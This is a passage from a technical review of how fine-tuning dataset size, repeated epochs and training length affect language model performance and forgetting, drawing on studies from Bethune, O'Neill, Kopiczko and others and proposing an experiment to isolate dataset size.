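This estimate may not apply to chat fine-tuning, which often takes a few hundred steps, because Morris and colleagues trained for a million. The threshold depends on how much a particular training run can fit. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives the usual definition of effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. A short run lowers that number, possibly by a great deal. It might not reach near-zero error even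 on 1,000 examples. If so, it would already be past the threshold, and more data should help. Nobody has shown that the threshold for chat fine-tuning is near 10,000 examples.

A pretrained language model can go through double descent. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) fine-tuned several models on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them deliberately mislabeled. Ma varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how much the adapter can fit, and kept the dataset size fixed. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to classify news articles, its test loss rose with rank and then fell slightly below its earlier minimum.

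The experiments on a small image model show how much the peak depends on training:

- Counting parameters didn't locate it. Even without an adapter, the model had more trainable parameters than examples, but it fitted 99% of the noisy labels only at rank 24, and test loss peaked at rank 64.
- Doubling the training from 40 to 80 epochs moved the peak to rank 32. With 20 epochs there was no peak.
- With clean labels, the peak flattened into a mild rise.
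- When Ma used clean validation data to choose the training settings and stopping point, the rise in loss shrank from 0.53 to 0.16. Every chosen model had stopped before fitting the noisy labels.

Ordinary fine-tuning is much closer to the last two cases. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and that early stopping and other regularisation tend to remove it.

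### Interference in language models

There is better evidence for overwriting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on pretraining text, and fitted

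increase in loss = c × Dᵝ ÷ ((1 + k × p) × N)ᵅ + e

D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants for each domain. For scientific papers, β is 0.30, so using ten times as many tokens doubles the part of the increase that depends on D. The increase grows smoothly with D, without a peak or recovery, and is smaller in larger models.

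Mixing in 1% pretraining text cuts the same part by three quarters for scientific papers, with little effect on how well the model learns the new domain, so a smaller dataset isn't the only remedy. This fits the regression example, where more fine-tuning variance in the well-learned direction could remove the damage. However, the measurements use continuous text instead of chat examples. Models may also have trained for longer on larger sets, because Bethune and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss.

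*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers a rival account of interference. A language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. If two directions overlap by 0.1, one feature active at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the model's reading of the other. This overlap does little harm in pretraining, because the text is so varied that any two features are rarely active together.

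Narrow fine-tuning data keeps activating the same features together, and on this theory training pushes their directions closer. If the overlap grows to 0.6, activating one feature on a general task makes the other falsely appear strongly active, which can lead the model to choose the wrong next token. Chen and colleagues designed a loss that limits this drift. Across three model families and 14 fine-tuning tasks, it did better than existing methods on both the new task and general abilities. This result supports limiting drift, but it doesn't favor this theory over others, because limiting drift would also help under other theories of forgetting. The theory also attributes the damage to narrow data, so it gives no reason to expect harm from a large, varied chat dataset.

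Longer training may matter more than either kind of overlap. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning removes unhelpful patterns from a model only early in training, for example in the first 1,000 updates, and mainly adds overfitted patterns after that.

### Which measured declines fit the theory

Loss of factual recall is the damage that best fits the idea of overwriting. In the formula, new data damages only the directions it covers. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that training on invented places with realistic names disrupted a model's memory of real places far more than training on places with random identifiers did.

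Javanmard and colleagues' advice to choose examples that the pretrained model finds hard, because these lie in the neglected directions, doesn't carry over so well to recall tasks. The hardest examples there are unknown facts, and training on them did the most damage. This is probably because the model learns a rule from each regression prompt that helps with every later prompt in the same direction, but learns no such rule from isolated facts.

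The maths scores from random OpenHermes samples also look like the two-direction example, since more data hurt the model that was already good at maths and helped the weaker one. Interference would produce this pattern, but nobody has tested whether it did. Javanmard and colleagues cite Akter and colleagues as evidence that large fine-tuning sets erase the benefits of pretraining, although the drop in maths scores in that study came with a similar gain in science.

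The theory doesn't cover declines caused by adding weaker examples, because every answer in the regression task is correct. Javanmard and colleagues call for high-quality data, by which they mean inputs that match the shift the model has to learn. Most data filters measure accuracy or helpfulness instead.

The InstructMining curve only resembles double descent. To show that the cause is the same, an experimenter would have to record the training loss at each dataset size and find that the peak is near the size where the model can no longer fit all its examples. If the cause is the same, training for more epochs should also move the peak to a larger dataset.

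## Separating new examples from repeated passes and longer training

Most of the declines described so far come from experiments that fixed the number of epochs, so models trained for longer on larger sets. Either the additional examples or the longer training could have caused the declines. One way to separate these effects is to hold the amount of training fixed and compare new examples with further passes over old ones.

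Two studies from 2026 separated the effect of new examples from that of repeated passes and longer training, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In one, new examples gave better results than repeated ones. In the other, a model trained 16 times on the same 400 examples did far better than one trained once on 6,400 examples.

### New examples on four business tasks

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten fine-tuned models on data from four customer tasks, called security, leasing, support and docs. A model revised each training response until it passed an automatic evaluation that the team had built with the customer. The responses should therefore contain few errors, and a larger set should be as good on average as a smaller one, so dilution is unlikely to explain any decline.

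In the simplest test, they trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two of the tasks. Tripling the examples lowered validation loss in all six model and dataset pairs, by a median of 14.4%. Loss fell by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security, with little difference between model sizes. But at a batch size of 8, tripling the examples also raises the number of updates from 625 to 1,875, so this test can't separate the effect of new examples from that of longer training.

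A follow-up study by O'Neill and colleagues, using two 8-billion-parameter models and three tasks, separates the effect of new examples from that of longer training. With the same batch size, two passes over 5,000 examples take as many updates as one pass over 10,000. In all 12 comparisons of this kind, the larger set gave a lower validation loss, by 16% on average.

They also report that going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average, and say that these comparisons too are matched on the total number of examples the model sees, counting repeats. That is impossible because they trained for one, two or four epochs, which gives totals of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 for the smaller set and 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 for the larger. These comparisons almost certainly match the number of epochs instead. Only the first 12 comparisons show that new examples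 help when the model trains for equally long.

### More passes over the same examples

With 5,000 examples, loss rose after about two epochs for every model, task and training method, and the increase reached 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The judge's grades held steady or improved through eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest loss would not have improved task performance.

The damage was to instruction following, measured by IFEval. In the worst case, full fine-tuning on the support task lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.78 before tuning to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. O'Neill and colleagues say that fine-tuning itself does most of the damage and extra passes only add to it. In this case, however, the extra passes did more damage, since accuracy fell by 0.05 over the first two epochs and by 0.39 over the next six. Their remark fits the extraction tasks better, where IFEval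 accuracy started low and then stayed level.

A larger dataset didn't make long training safer. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs gave a higher loss than the best shorter run in all 12 series. IFEval accuracy fell between one and four epochs in ten of the 12, by 0.15 on average. Each score comes from only 50 prompts and can have a standard error of 0.07, so the fall across ten series is more convincing than any single fall.

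LoRA didn't prevent the damage either. At the same number of epochs, it matched full fine-tuning on the customer tasks and clearly beat it on leasing, but IFEval accuracy fell by similar amounts with both methods. In the later tests of factual recall, LoRA models also lost about as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

One further run suggests that repetition isn't the only cause. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs at a constant learning rate, instead of letting the rate decay as usual. The loss was nearly the same (0.13, against 0.14 with decay), but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39, and the task score was lower too. Both models saw the same examples equally often, so the number of repeats can't explain the difference. Summed over the run, a constant rate is roughly twice one that decays from the same peak, which lets the weights move further.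 This is a single run on one task, but if the result holds up, matching the number of updates isn't enough to match the amount of training, because the size of the updates also matters.

The study covers only four tasks, and its judge wasn't independent of the training data. A more important limitation here is that the 12 comparisons that favour new examples all measure validation loss, which can improve while judged quality worsens, or the reverse. Lower loss with new examples therefore doesn't establish that the models wrote better answers.

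### Repetition with long reasoning traces

Some models write out thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often teach this with reasoning traces from another model, the teacher. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on random subsets of such traces, ranging from 200 to 51,200 examples. They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of epochs.

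The benchmarks were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In one experiment, Olmo3-7B trained on maths solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher model. One pass over 6,400 examples gave an average accuracy of 10.6%, while 16 passes over 400 examples gave 26.1% with the same 6,400 updates.

A developer could train four times as long as in each 6,400-update run by adding new examples or by making more passes over the old ones. The last two columns give the average accuracy after 25,600 updates.

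| Starting run | Accuracy | Four times the examples | Four times the passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,400 examples, 1 pass | 10.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 3,200 examples, 2 passes | 17.3 | 18.5 | 33.3 |
| 1,600 examples, 4 passes | 22.1 | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| 800 examples, 8 passes | 25.4 | 33.3 | 30.1 |

When a model had seen its examples four times or fewer, further passes helped far more than new examples. After eight passes, new examples helped slightly more, but the three-point gap is between single runs and could be due to chance. The results show that a single pass makes poor use of this kind of data. They don't show that a larger dataset does harm, since accuracy also rose with new examples in every row.

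With a much weaker teacher, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 at 16 passes raised average accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

Too much repetition can also hurt performance. In the main experiments, which used traces on mixed subjects and 51,200 updates, Qwen3-4B reached 29.1% with eight epochs but only 12.4% with 128. Olmo3-7B stayed at about 38% from 16 epochs to 128. All three models stopped improving at about the point where they could correctly predict nearly every token of their training examples. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using that as a signal to stop training.

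They trained each setting only once, but the advantage of repetition is large and appears in all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The learning rate is a more serious concern, because they tuned it for one pass over 51,200 examples and used the same value everywhere else. That should favour the single pass at the largest budget, where repetition still did better. At 6,400 updates, however, the rate may have been too low for a single pass, which could explain some of the 15-point gap.

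### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain came from models reaching an answer more often. Kopiczko and colleagues let each model write up to 30,000 tokens per problem and counted attempts cut off at that limit as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch of training and about 89% after 32 epochs.

For GPQA they also report how often the finished answers were right, which splits the score into two parts:

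accuracy = share of attempts finished × accuracy among finished attempts

| Training (51,200 updates) | Attempts finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51,200 examples, 1 pass | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 12,800 examples, 4 passes | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 3,200 examples, 16 passes | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy and the share of finished attempts both tripled, while accuracy among finished attempts barely changed. (The main results give lower GPQA scores for these settings, 11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%, but in the same order.) Repetition may still have improved the reasoning. If the single-pass model finished mostly the easier questions, then its 43.0% was scored on an easier set than the 40.6% of the model trained with repetition, and the 40.6% is the better result.

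The reason repetition teaches a model to finish is less clear. All three models trained on 51,200 endings, so the number of endings can't explain it. Kopiczko and colleagues think repeated exposure helps a model learn the convention of concluding a long argument, but they leave the mechanism as an open problem. They also found that more epochs made the models' next-token predictions more confident, even on held-out traces. Perhaps more confident predictions lead to fewer random digressions over thousands of tokens, so the model reaches the end more often, but they didn't test this.

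Training on wrong solutions often worked at least as well as training on correct ones. Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA after 16 epochs on traces with wrong final answers, compared with 23.4% after training on correct traces, and the two models scored about the same on AIME. The wrong traces may come from harder problems, which could make them more instructive. Still, the result fits the idea that the model was mostly learning how to carry out and conclude a long solution.

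### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that validation loss rose as the number of epochs increased, but Kopiczko and colleagues also saw accuracy on the tests improve. Customers' grades likewise gave O'Neill and colleagues little reason to object to repetition, so the studies reached different conclusions about it because they gave different weight to loss.

They still differ on how much repetition improves the answers, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Responses in the Baseten data average between about 170 and 3,000 tokens, depending on the task, while the reasoning traces run up to 10,000. Repetition seems mainly to teach a model to finish its responses, and a model that can already finish a short reply has little to gain from that.

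The starting models also matter. Kopiczko and colleagues began with checkpoints that had received no instruction tuning. O'Neill and colleagues also call their models base models, but Qwen3-8B's IFEval score of 0.78 before any fine-tuning suggests that it could already follow instructions well. Such a model has more of that ability to lose during eight passes over one narrow task. The repetition study could easily have missed a loss of instruction-following ability because it measured forgetting with MMLU, scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. On MMLU, many passes over 200 examples lowered scores less than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

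*Zipping the Thought* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the form of the data matters. It compares 384,000 examples seen once with 6,000 seen 64 times, on two models with 3 billion parameters. New examples had a bigger relative advantage when the reasoning was compressed than when it was written out in full. Seeing the 6,000 examples 64 times instead of once improved results with the compressed form called "composed" but worsened them with the one called "implicit". So even for reasoning data, there is no general answer to whether a developer should repeat examples.

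### After reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These developers care about the score after reinforcement learning, which the score after fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict.

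In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 12 billion parameters using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In one comparison on a maths test, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 5% lower when fine-tuned on varied data than on repeated data, but 5.94% higher once both versions had gone through reinforcement learning. Some of the runs with repeated data also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not be the only cause of the difference.

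In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Training for eight epochs instead of two on the same data gave a better score after fine-tuning but a worse model after reinforcement learning. Here too, eight epochs meant four times as many updates, so they can't separate the effect of repeating examples from the effect of training for longer.

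Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct answer if the model produces one among its attempts. If fine-tuning has made the model highly confident, its attempts at a problem will be similar and may all be wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of lost variety. They found that validation loss after fine-tuning and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts both predicted the final ranking of the Llama models well, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.75 for ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning.

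The rising loss in the other two studies is therefore more important than it seemed. It is a poor guide to how well a model answers now, but it may indicate how much the model can still improve. This prediction is also uncertain, because Kang and colleagues reported each recipe's best result from at least four reinforcement-learning runs and several checkpoints, and they tested only maths.

### Separate sweeps of epochs and examples

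Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied epochs and examples separately in *EvoLM*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained it further on mostly mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on maths problems with a batch size of 128. They tested it on maths and on kinds of reasoning that the fine-tuning data didn't cover, such as logic puzzles and questions about code.

| What they varied | Examples | Epochs | Updates (approx.) | Maths tests | Other reasoning tests |
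| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs | 100,000 | 1 to 32 | 781 to 25,000 | Improved, then level from about 8 epochs | Best at 2 to 4 epochs, then fell |
| Examples | 50,000 to 400,000 | 1 | 391 to 3,125 | Improved throughout | Fluctuated and sometimes fell |

More epochs and more examples both improved maths, risked weakening other reasoning, and left less for reinforcement learning to add. In the second sweep the model never saw an example twice, so repetition can't explain any decline there. Longer training on a single subject is the obvious candidate, but the model was small and its scores fluctuated, so the evidence of a decline is weak.

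Four passes over 100,000 examples and one pass over 400,000 both take 3,125 updates, so comparing those two models would show the effect of repetition directly. Qi and colleagues discuss the two sweeps separately and don't make this comparison, though they do for reinforcement learning, where several passes over a moderate set usually beat fewer passes over a larger one.

They also divided 100,000 examples between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Maths scores improved as fine-tuning got more of the examples, but rose little beyond about 70,000. Scores on other reasoning were best when fine-tuning got only 10,000. A developer with a fixed number of examples may therefore prefer a small fine-tuning set, even if a larger one does no damage, because the remaining examples are more useful for reinforcement learning.

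### Two trillion tokens without a decline

If longer training causes the harm, larger batches should reduce it, because they let a model see more data in fewer updates. One very large run is consistent with this. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their Loopie models on 2 trillion tokens of supervised data in about ten epochs, counting only response tokens towards the loss, as in ordinary instruction tuning. Scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and harder reasoning tests kept rising throughout, and evaluation loss stayed close to training loss.

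Each batch contained at least 128 million tokens, compared with 128,000 to 1 million in ordinary fine-tuning. The run therefore took at most about 15,600 updates (2 trillion ÷ 128 million), less than a third of the 51,200 in Kopiczko and colleagues' longest runs. Gao and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many examples keeps any one update from fitting a few of them too closely.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. They report that conventional fine-tuning lowered general scores, but their run also used longer sequences and vastly more data, covering instructions, reasoning, code, maths and tool use. The supervised data had more than half as many tokens as the 3.5 trillion used in pretraining. A model at that stage can still learn a lot of general knowledge from its fine-tuning data, so the rising MMLU scores may partly reflect new knowledge. The run shows that a huge supervised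 dataset, repeated ten times, needn't damage general abilities, but it doesn't show whether a chat dataset of 50,000 examples would harm a model that has finished a much longer pretraining.

### An experiment that isolates dataset size

The number of updates equals examples times epochs divided by batch size, so changing the number of examples always changes at least one of the other three quantities. An experimenter can vary dataset size in several ways, changing a different quantity each time, and see whether the result stays the same. The following plan uses random subsets of one pool in three sizes.

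| Held fixed | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples | 16,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 epochs, batches of 32 | 125 updates | 500 updates | 2,000 updates |
| 500 updates, batches of 32 | 16 epochs | 4 epochs | 1 epoch |
| 4 epochs, 500 updates | Batches of 8 | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 |

The first row is the usual comparison. If scores fall with size in that row but hold steady in the other two, longer training is the likely cause. If they fall only in the second row, the cause is probably too few passes over the larger sets, as with the reasoning traces. If scores fall in all three rows, that would be strong evidence that adding distinct examples can itself do harm.

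Each setting needs its own learning rate, because the best rate can change with batch size and length of training, and a shared rate would favour whichever setting it suited. The experimenter should choose each rate by the score being studied, measured on questions set aside for tuning, because the rate with the lowest loss may not give the best answers. Recording how often the models finish their answers would also help distinguish a gain in finishing from a gain in knowledge or reasoning.

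Every setting also needs several runs, each with a new random subset and a new seed. The middle column is the same setting in all three rows, so there are seven settings. Four learning rates with five runs each bring the total to 140 training runs. A well-funded group can afford this, given that Harada and colleagues trained more than a thousand models.

Kopiczko and colleagues' grid covers the first two rows for reasoning traces, but with one seed and one tuned learning rate per model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) comes closer to the full plan. With 640 updates in every run, eight passes over a smaller set of reasoning traces clearly beat one pass over a larger set. When the number of epochs was also kept equal by using larger batches for the larger set, the model with more distinct examples did better. Both results concern long reasoning traces, so the same test could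 give a different result on a chat pool such as OpenOrca, where Cao and colleagues reported their decline.

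## Tasks and models for which more data keeps helping

A thousand examples can be enough for good chat answers because every example shows the style that the model has to learn. Fixing a bug in a large program takes many skills, such as knowing where to look and when to run the tests, and one example shows only some of them. Experiments on such tasks have found that models keep improving well past a thousand examples. The gains shrink as the dataset grows, though, and they don't always carry over to tasks outside the training data.

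### Gains per doubling

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, had an OpenAI model invent about 64,000 tasks with answers, starting from only 15 existing examples. They fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on subsets of 250 to 64,000 examples. Scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of dataset size:

score = a + b × log₂(examples)

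Here b is the number of points each doubling adds. Going from 250 to 64,000 examples takes eight doublings. The first requires 250 new examples and the last requires 32,000, for about the same gain.

Fine-tuning T5 on 64,000 examples raised its score from 24.3 to 51.9 on a collection of unfamiliar written tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, and from 20.6 to 42.0 on LMentry, a test of basic language skills. The researchers checked 200 of the examples by hand and found only 113 fully correct. But those 200 covered 117 different kinds of task, and this variety probably explains why adding examples kept helping despite the errors.

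With a curve like this, when to stop adding data depends on what each example costs. Honovich and colleagues estimate about $0.02 for a generated example and at least $0.50 for one written by a person. At those prices, the last doubling would cost about $640 with generated examples or at least $16,000 with human-written ones.

Training ran for three epochs with batches of 16, so the smallest dataset gave about 47 updates and the largest 12,000. Longer training may account for some of the improvement.

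*Learning to Learn from Context* reports a similar curve on a much harder task, rising at every dataset size. The model had to answer questions about a long document in the prompt, such as a court opinion or a game manual. To stop the teacher model from answering from memory, the researchers changed names and numbers in the documents. They kept a question only if the teacher did much better with the document than without it. The test, CL-bench, counts an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement on a list.

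| Examples | CL-bench score | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.7 | |
| 100 | 16.0 | |
| 1,000 | 20.2 | 1.3 |
| 9,625 | 22.8 | 0.8 |

The gain per doubling may be shrinking, but the apparent decline could easily be due to chance, because with 1,899 test tasks each score has a standard error of almost one point. Here too, the number of updates rose with the data, from about 9 to about 900.

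The choice of teacher mattered as much as a nearly tenfold increase in data. When three different teachers answered the same questions, the students trained on their answers scored between 19.7 and 22.8, a range of 3.1 points. Surprisingly, the strongest teacher produced the lowest-scoring student. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 9,625 examples added 2.6 points.

The full dataset also changed abilities that CL-bench doesn't measure. Scores rose by 14.0 points on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and by 16.4 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On SimpleQA, which asks for facts without supplying a document, accuracy fell from 20.9% to 18.7%. The loss is small, and the researchers measured it only at the largest size, so it may not grow with the dataset, but it resembles the loss of recall in the closed-book experiments.

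### Ten abilities with different curves

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Instruction Tuning*, measured ten abilities separately. They fine-tuned Chinese versions of LLaMA with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on equal numbers of examples for each ability, from one to 1,000. Human annotators had checked every example. The abilities responded very differently:

- Code, biology and history kept improving as the dataset grew.
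- Creative writing improved quickly and then levelled off.
- Ethics and role-play hardly changed with either more data or a larger model.

These results seem to fit the idea that style takes few examples and harder skills take more. However, in the tests of creative writing, role-play and code, a model earned a point if it gave the reference answer a higher probability than several deliberately damaged versions, and it didn't write anything itself. The plateau in creative writing therefore means that the model stopped getting better at telling suitable text from unsuitable text, but its own stories might still have been improving. Each ability also had only 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of up to five points.

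In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ kept improving at open-ended writing as they added data, while its results in maths and code stayed flat.

Ji and colleagues used between 200,000 and 2 million examples, while the comparison of ten abilities stopped at 10,000 in total. The source of the data may matter more than this difference in size. Ji and colleagues trained on machine-written examples. Song and colleagues also tried a machine-written set, with answers by GPT-4, and many abilities stayed close to random guessing even with 41,000 examples. Machine-written answers from that period could teach a model to write fluently but still be too unreliable, or too easy, to teach it much maths.

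Song and colleagues then used their curves to design a better dataset. They cut ethics and role-play from 1,000 examples each to 64 and added examples of other abilities to keep the total at 10,000. They also built a larger human-checked set and added different amounts of machine-written data to it. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AGIEval, a set of exam questions.

| Training data | After 5 epochs | After 15 epochs |
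| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 human-checked, equal shares | 31.59 | 34.76 |
| 10,000 human-checked, rebalanced | 35.82 | 35.18 |
| 40,000 human-checked | 36.41 | 38.85 |
| 40,000 human-checked, 2,560 machine-written | 37.08 | 39.88 |
| 40,000 human-checked, 41,000 machine-written | 32.69 | 34.38 |

Rebalancing helped a lot after 5 epochs but only slightly after 15. The larger human-checked set did even better, but adding 41,000 machine-written examples cancelled the gain. The apparent peak at an intermediate size is probably also due to dilution.

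### Software tasks

The largest improvement comes from software engineering. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on records of successful attempts by two stronger models. Each record, called a trajectory, contains the stronger model's reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. The training loss excludes the results because the computer produces them.

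SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. To solve one, the model has to find the relevant code, change it and pass all the project's tests. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the training data grew from zero to about 60,000 samples, though the curve flattened after 48,000. The model also took fewer steps per problem, about 94 instead of 115.

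The 60,000 samples may not be distinct examples. The researchers list 12,567 trajectories in their final dataset and trained for five epochs, which makes 62,835 samples counting repeats. If the 60,000 figure also counts repeats, the plateau began near the end of the fourth pass over the same trajectories. The curve would then show the effect of longer training and would be little evidence of how many examples the task needs.

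Even if all the samples were distinct, the plateau would be hard to confirm. Going from 48,000 to 60,000 is only a third of a doubling, so a logarithmic curve would rise very little over that range. Each score also has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the model's success rate past the plateau, to 61.4%. It also raised the success rate of a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, from 27.6% after fine-tuning to 33.4%.

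### Gains that stay close to the training tasks

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do office work, such as turning several spreadsheets into a report. They collected real files from the web, had one language model write tasks and grading criteria based on them, and used another model's solutions as training data.

They then tested the model on 100 new tasks from the same process and on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks designed by experts.

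| Training trajectories | New tasks from the same process (0 to 1) | GDPval (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.254 | 32.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.486 | 43.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.507 | 44.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.617 | 45.5 |

The first 1,000 trajectories brought 83% of the total gain on GDPval but only 64% of the gain on Pan and colleagues' own held-out tasks. They reasonably take the levelling off on GDPval as a sign that they haven't overfitted that benchmark. But the later trajectories may mostly have taught the model what their own tasks and grading criteria are like. The held-out tasks are new to the model, but they were generated by the same process as the training tasks, so success on them is weaker evidence of general skill.

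Pan and colleagues also found that GDPval scores could still improve after training on 3,000 trajectories, which gave a score of 45.3. Including about 1,000 more tasks in supervised fine-tuning gave 45.5, while using those tasks for reinforcement learning gave 51.0.

Some of this difference arises because the model didn't finish every task. It produced a file on 86.8% of tasks before fine-tuning, 78.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 90.9% after reinforcement learning. If unfinished tasks score zero, finished tasks averaged about 58 points after supervised fine-tuning and 56 after reinforcement learning, so finishing more often could account for the whole improvement in the average. But on tasks that both models finished, the judge preferred the reinforcement-learning model's work more often, so quality probably improved too.

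### A gain that hides a loss

Results can also move in opposite directions on the tasks a dataset covers and the tasks it leaves out. *PhysFieldBench* (Ma, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can interpret images of physical fields, such as the airflow around a car or the temperature patterns in a storm. In one of its 24 tasks, the model sees the flow around two cars and has to decide which car has more drag.

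Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 18 of the tasks and kept the other six out of training. Because the tasks offer different numbers of answer choices, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100:

score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On a task with two choices, 75% accuracy therefore gives a score of 50. The last column below is the average over all 24 tasks, calculated from the other two scores.

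| Training | Examples | 18 covered tasks | 6 held-out tasks | All 24 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 2,250 | 52.59 | 25.83 | 45.9 |
| Final answers only | 4,500 | 58.15 | 16.17 | 47.7 |
| Written reasoning | 1,012 | 28.7 | 22.3 | 27.1 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 1,012 + 2,000 | 45.4 | 33.3 | 42.4 |

Doubling the answer-only data raised the score on covered tasks by 5.56 points and lowered the score on held-out tasks by 9.66. The overall average still rose because the benchmark has three times as many covered tasks as held-out ones. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the model trained on 4,500 examples, although it did worst on held-out tasks.

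Whether the larger set is better depends on how often users bring tasks that the training data didn't cover. If h is the share of such tasks, then

overall change = 5.56 × (1 − h) − 9.66 × h

The change is positive in the benchmark, where h is 0.25, and becomes negative once h exceeds about 0.37.

One explanation is that the model learned shortcuts. An answer-only example pairs an image with a letter, and the model can fit it using any visual cue that happens to predict the letter on that task. More examples of the same 18 tasks would make the model rely more on those cues, which might mislead it on other tasks. The model trained on written reasoning did better on the held-out tasks than the one trained on 4,500 answers, with less than a quarter as many examples. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, since the reasoning also gave the model more text to learn from.

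The reversal could be chance. The held-out tasks contain 290 questions in total, most with only two choices, so guessing correctly is easy. Each held-out score has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The scores of two independent models would have to differ by about 15 points to be significantly different at the 5% level.

### Larger models and larger datasets

The best dataset size may also depend on model size. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on questions and answers they generated from books and medical texts. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with about 25,000 to 30,000 examples, and the 14-billion-parameter model with 40,000.

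Their method estimates how much a training example z should help on a validation question v:

influence(z, v) = Σ over epochs of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between g and u)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on v, and u is the gradient of the loss on z, adjusted as the optimiser would adjust it. The cosine is 1 if an update on z would move the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on v fastest. It is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and negative if the update would increase the loss on v. Fan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes instructions for generating examples, rewarding it when the examples had high influence.

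The formula also helps explain why an example's value isn't fixed. Both gradients depend on the model's current weights, so an example that would help an untrained model may do nothing, or do harm, after the model has trained on 30,000 others. A larger model starts from different weights and has more room to fit new material without disturbing what it has already learned, so its best dataset size could be larger.

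Other experiments give this idea mixed support. Bethune and colleagues measured less forgetting in larger models fine-tuned on plain text. But Ye and colleagues found that training on unknown facts damaged a 70-billion-parameter model's recall more than an 8-billion-parameter model's. In the comparison of ten abilities, a larger model helped most with academic subjects and hardly at all with ethics or role-play.

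Two best sizes from one study are weak evidence for a rule. A lucky run could also have determined which size came out best, as in the InstructMining search. Fan and colleagues used the same trained instruction writer for every model size. Since their default target was the 8-billion-parameter model, the data may have suited that model better than the larger one. Their reported accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, isn't an independent test because they used the exam's test questions to calculate influence.

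### Harder examples

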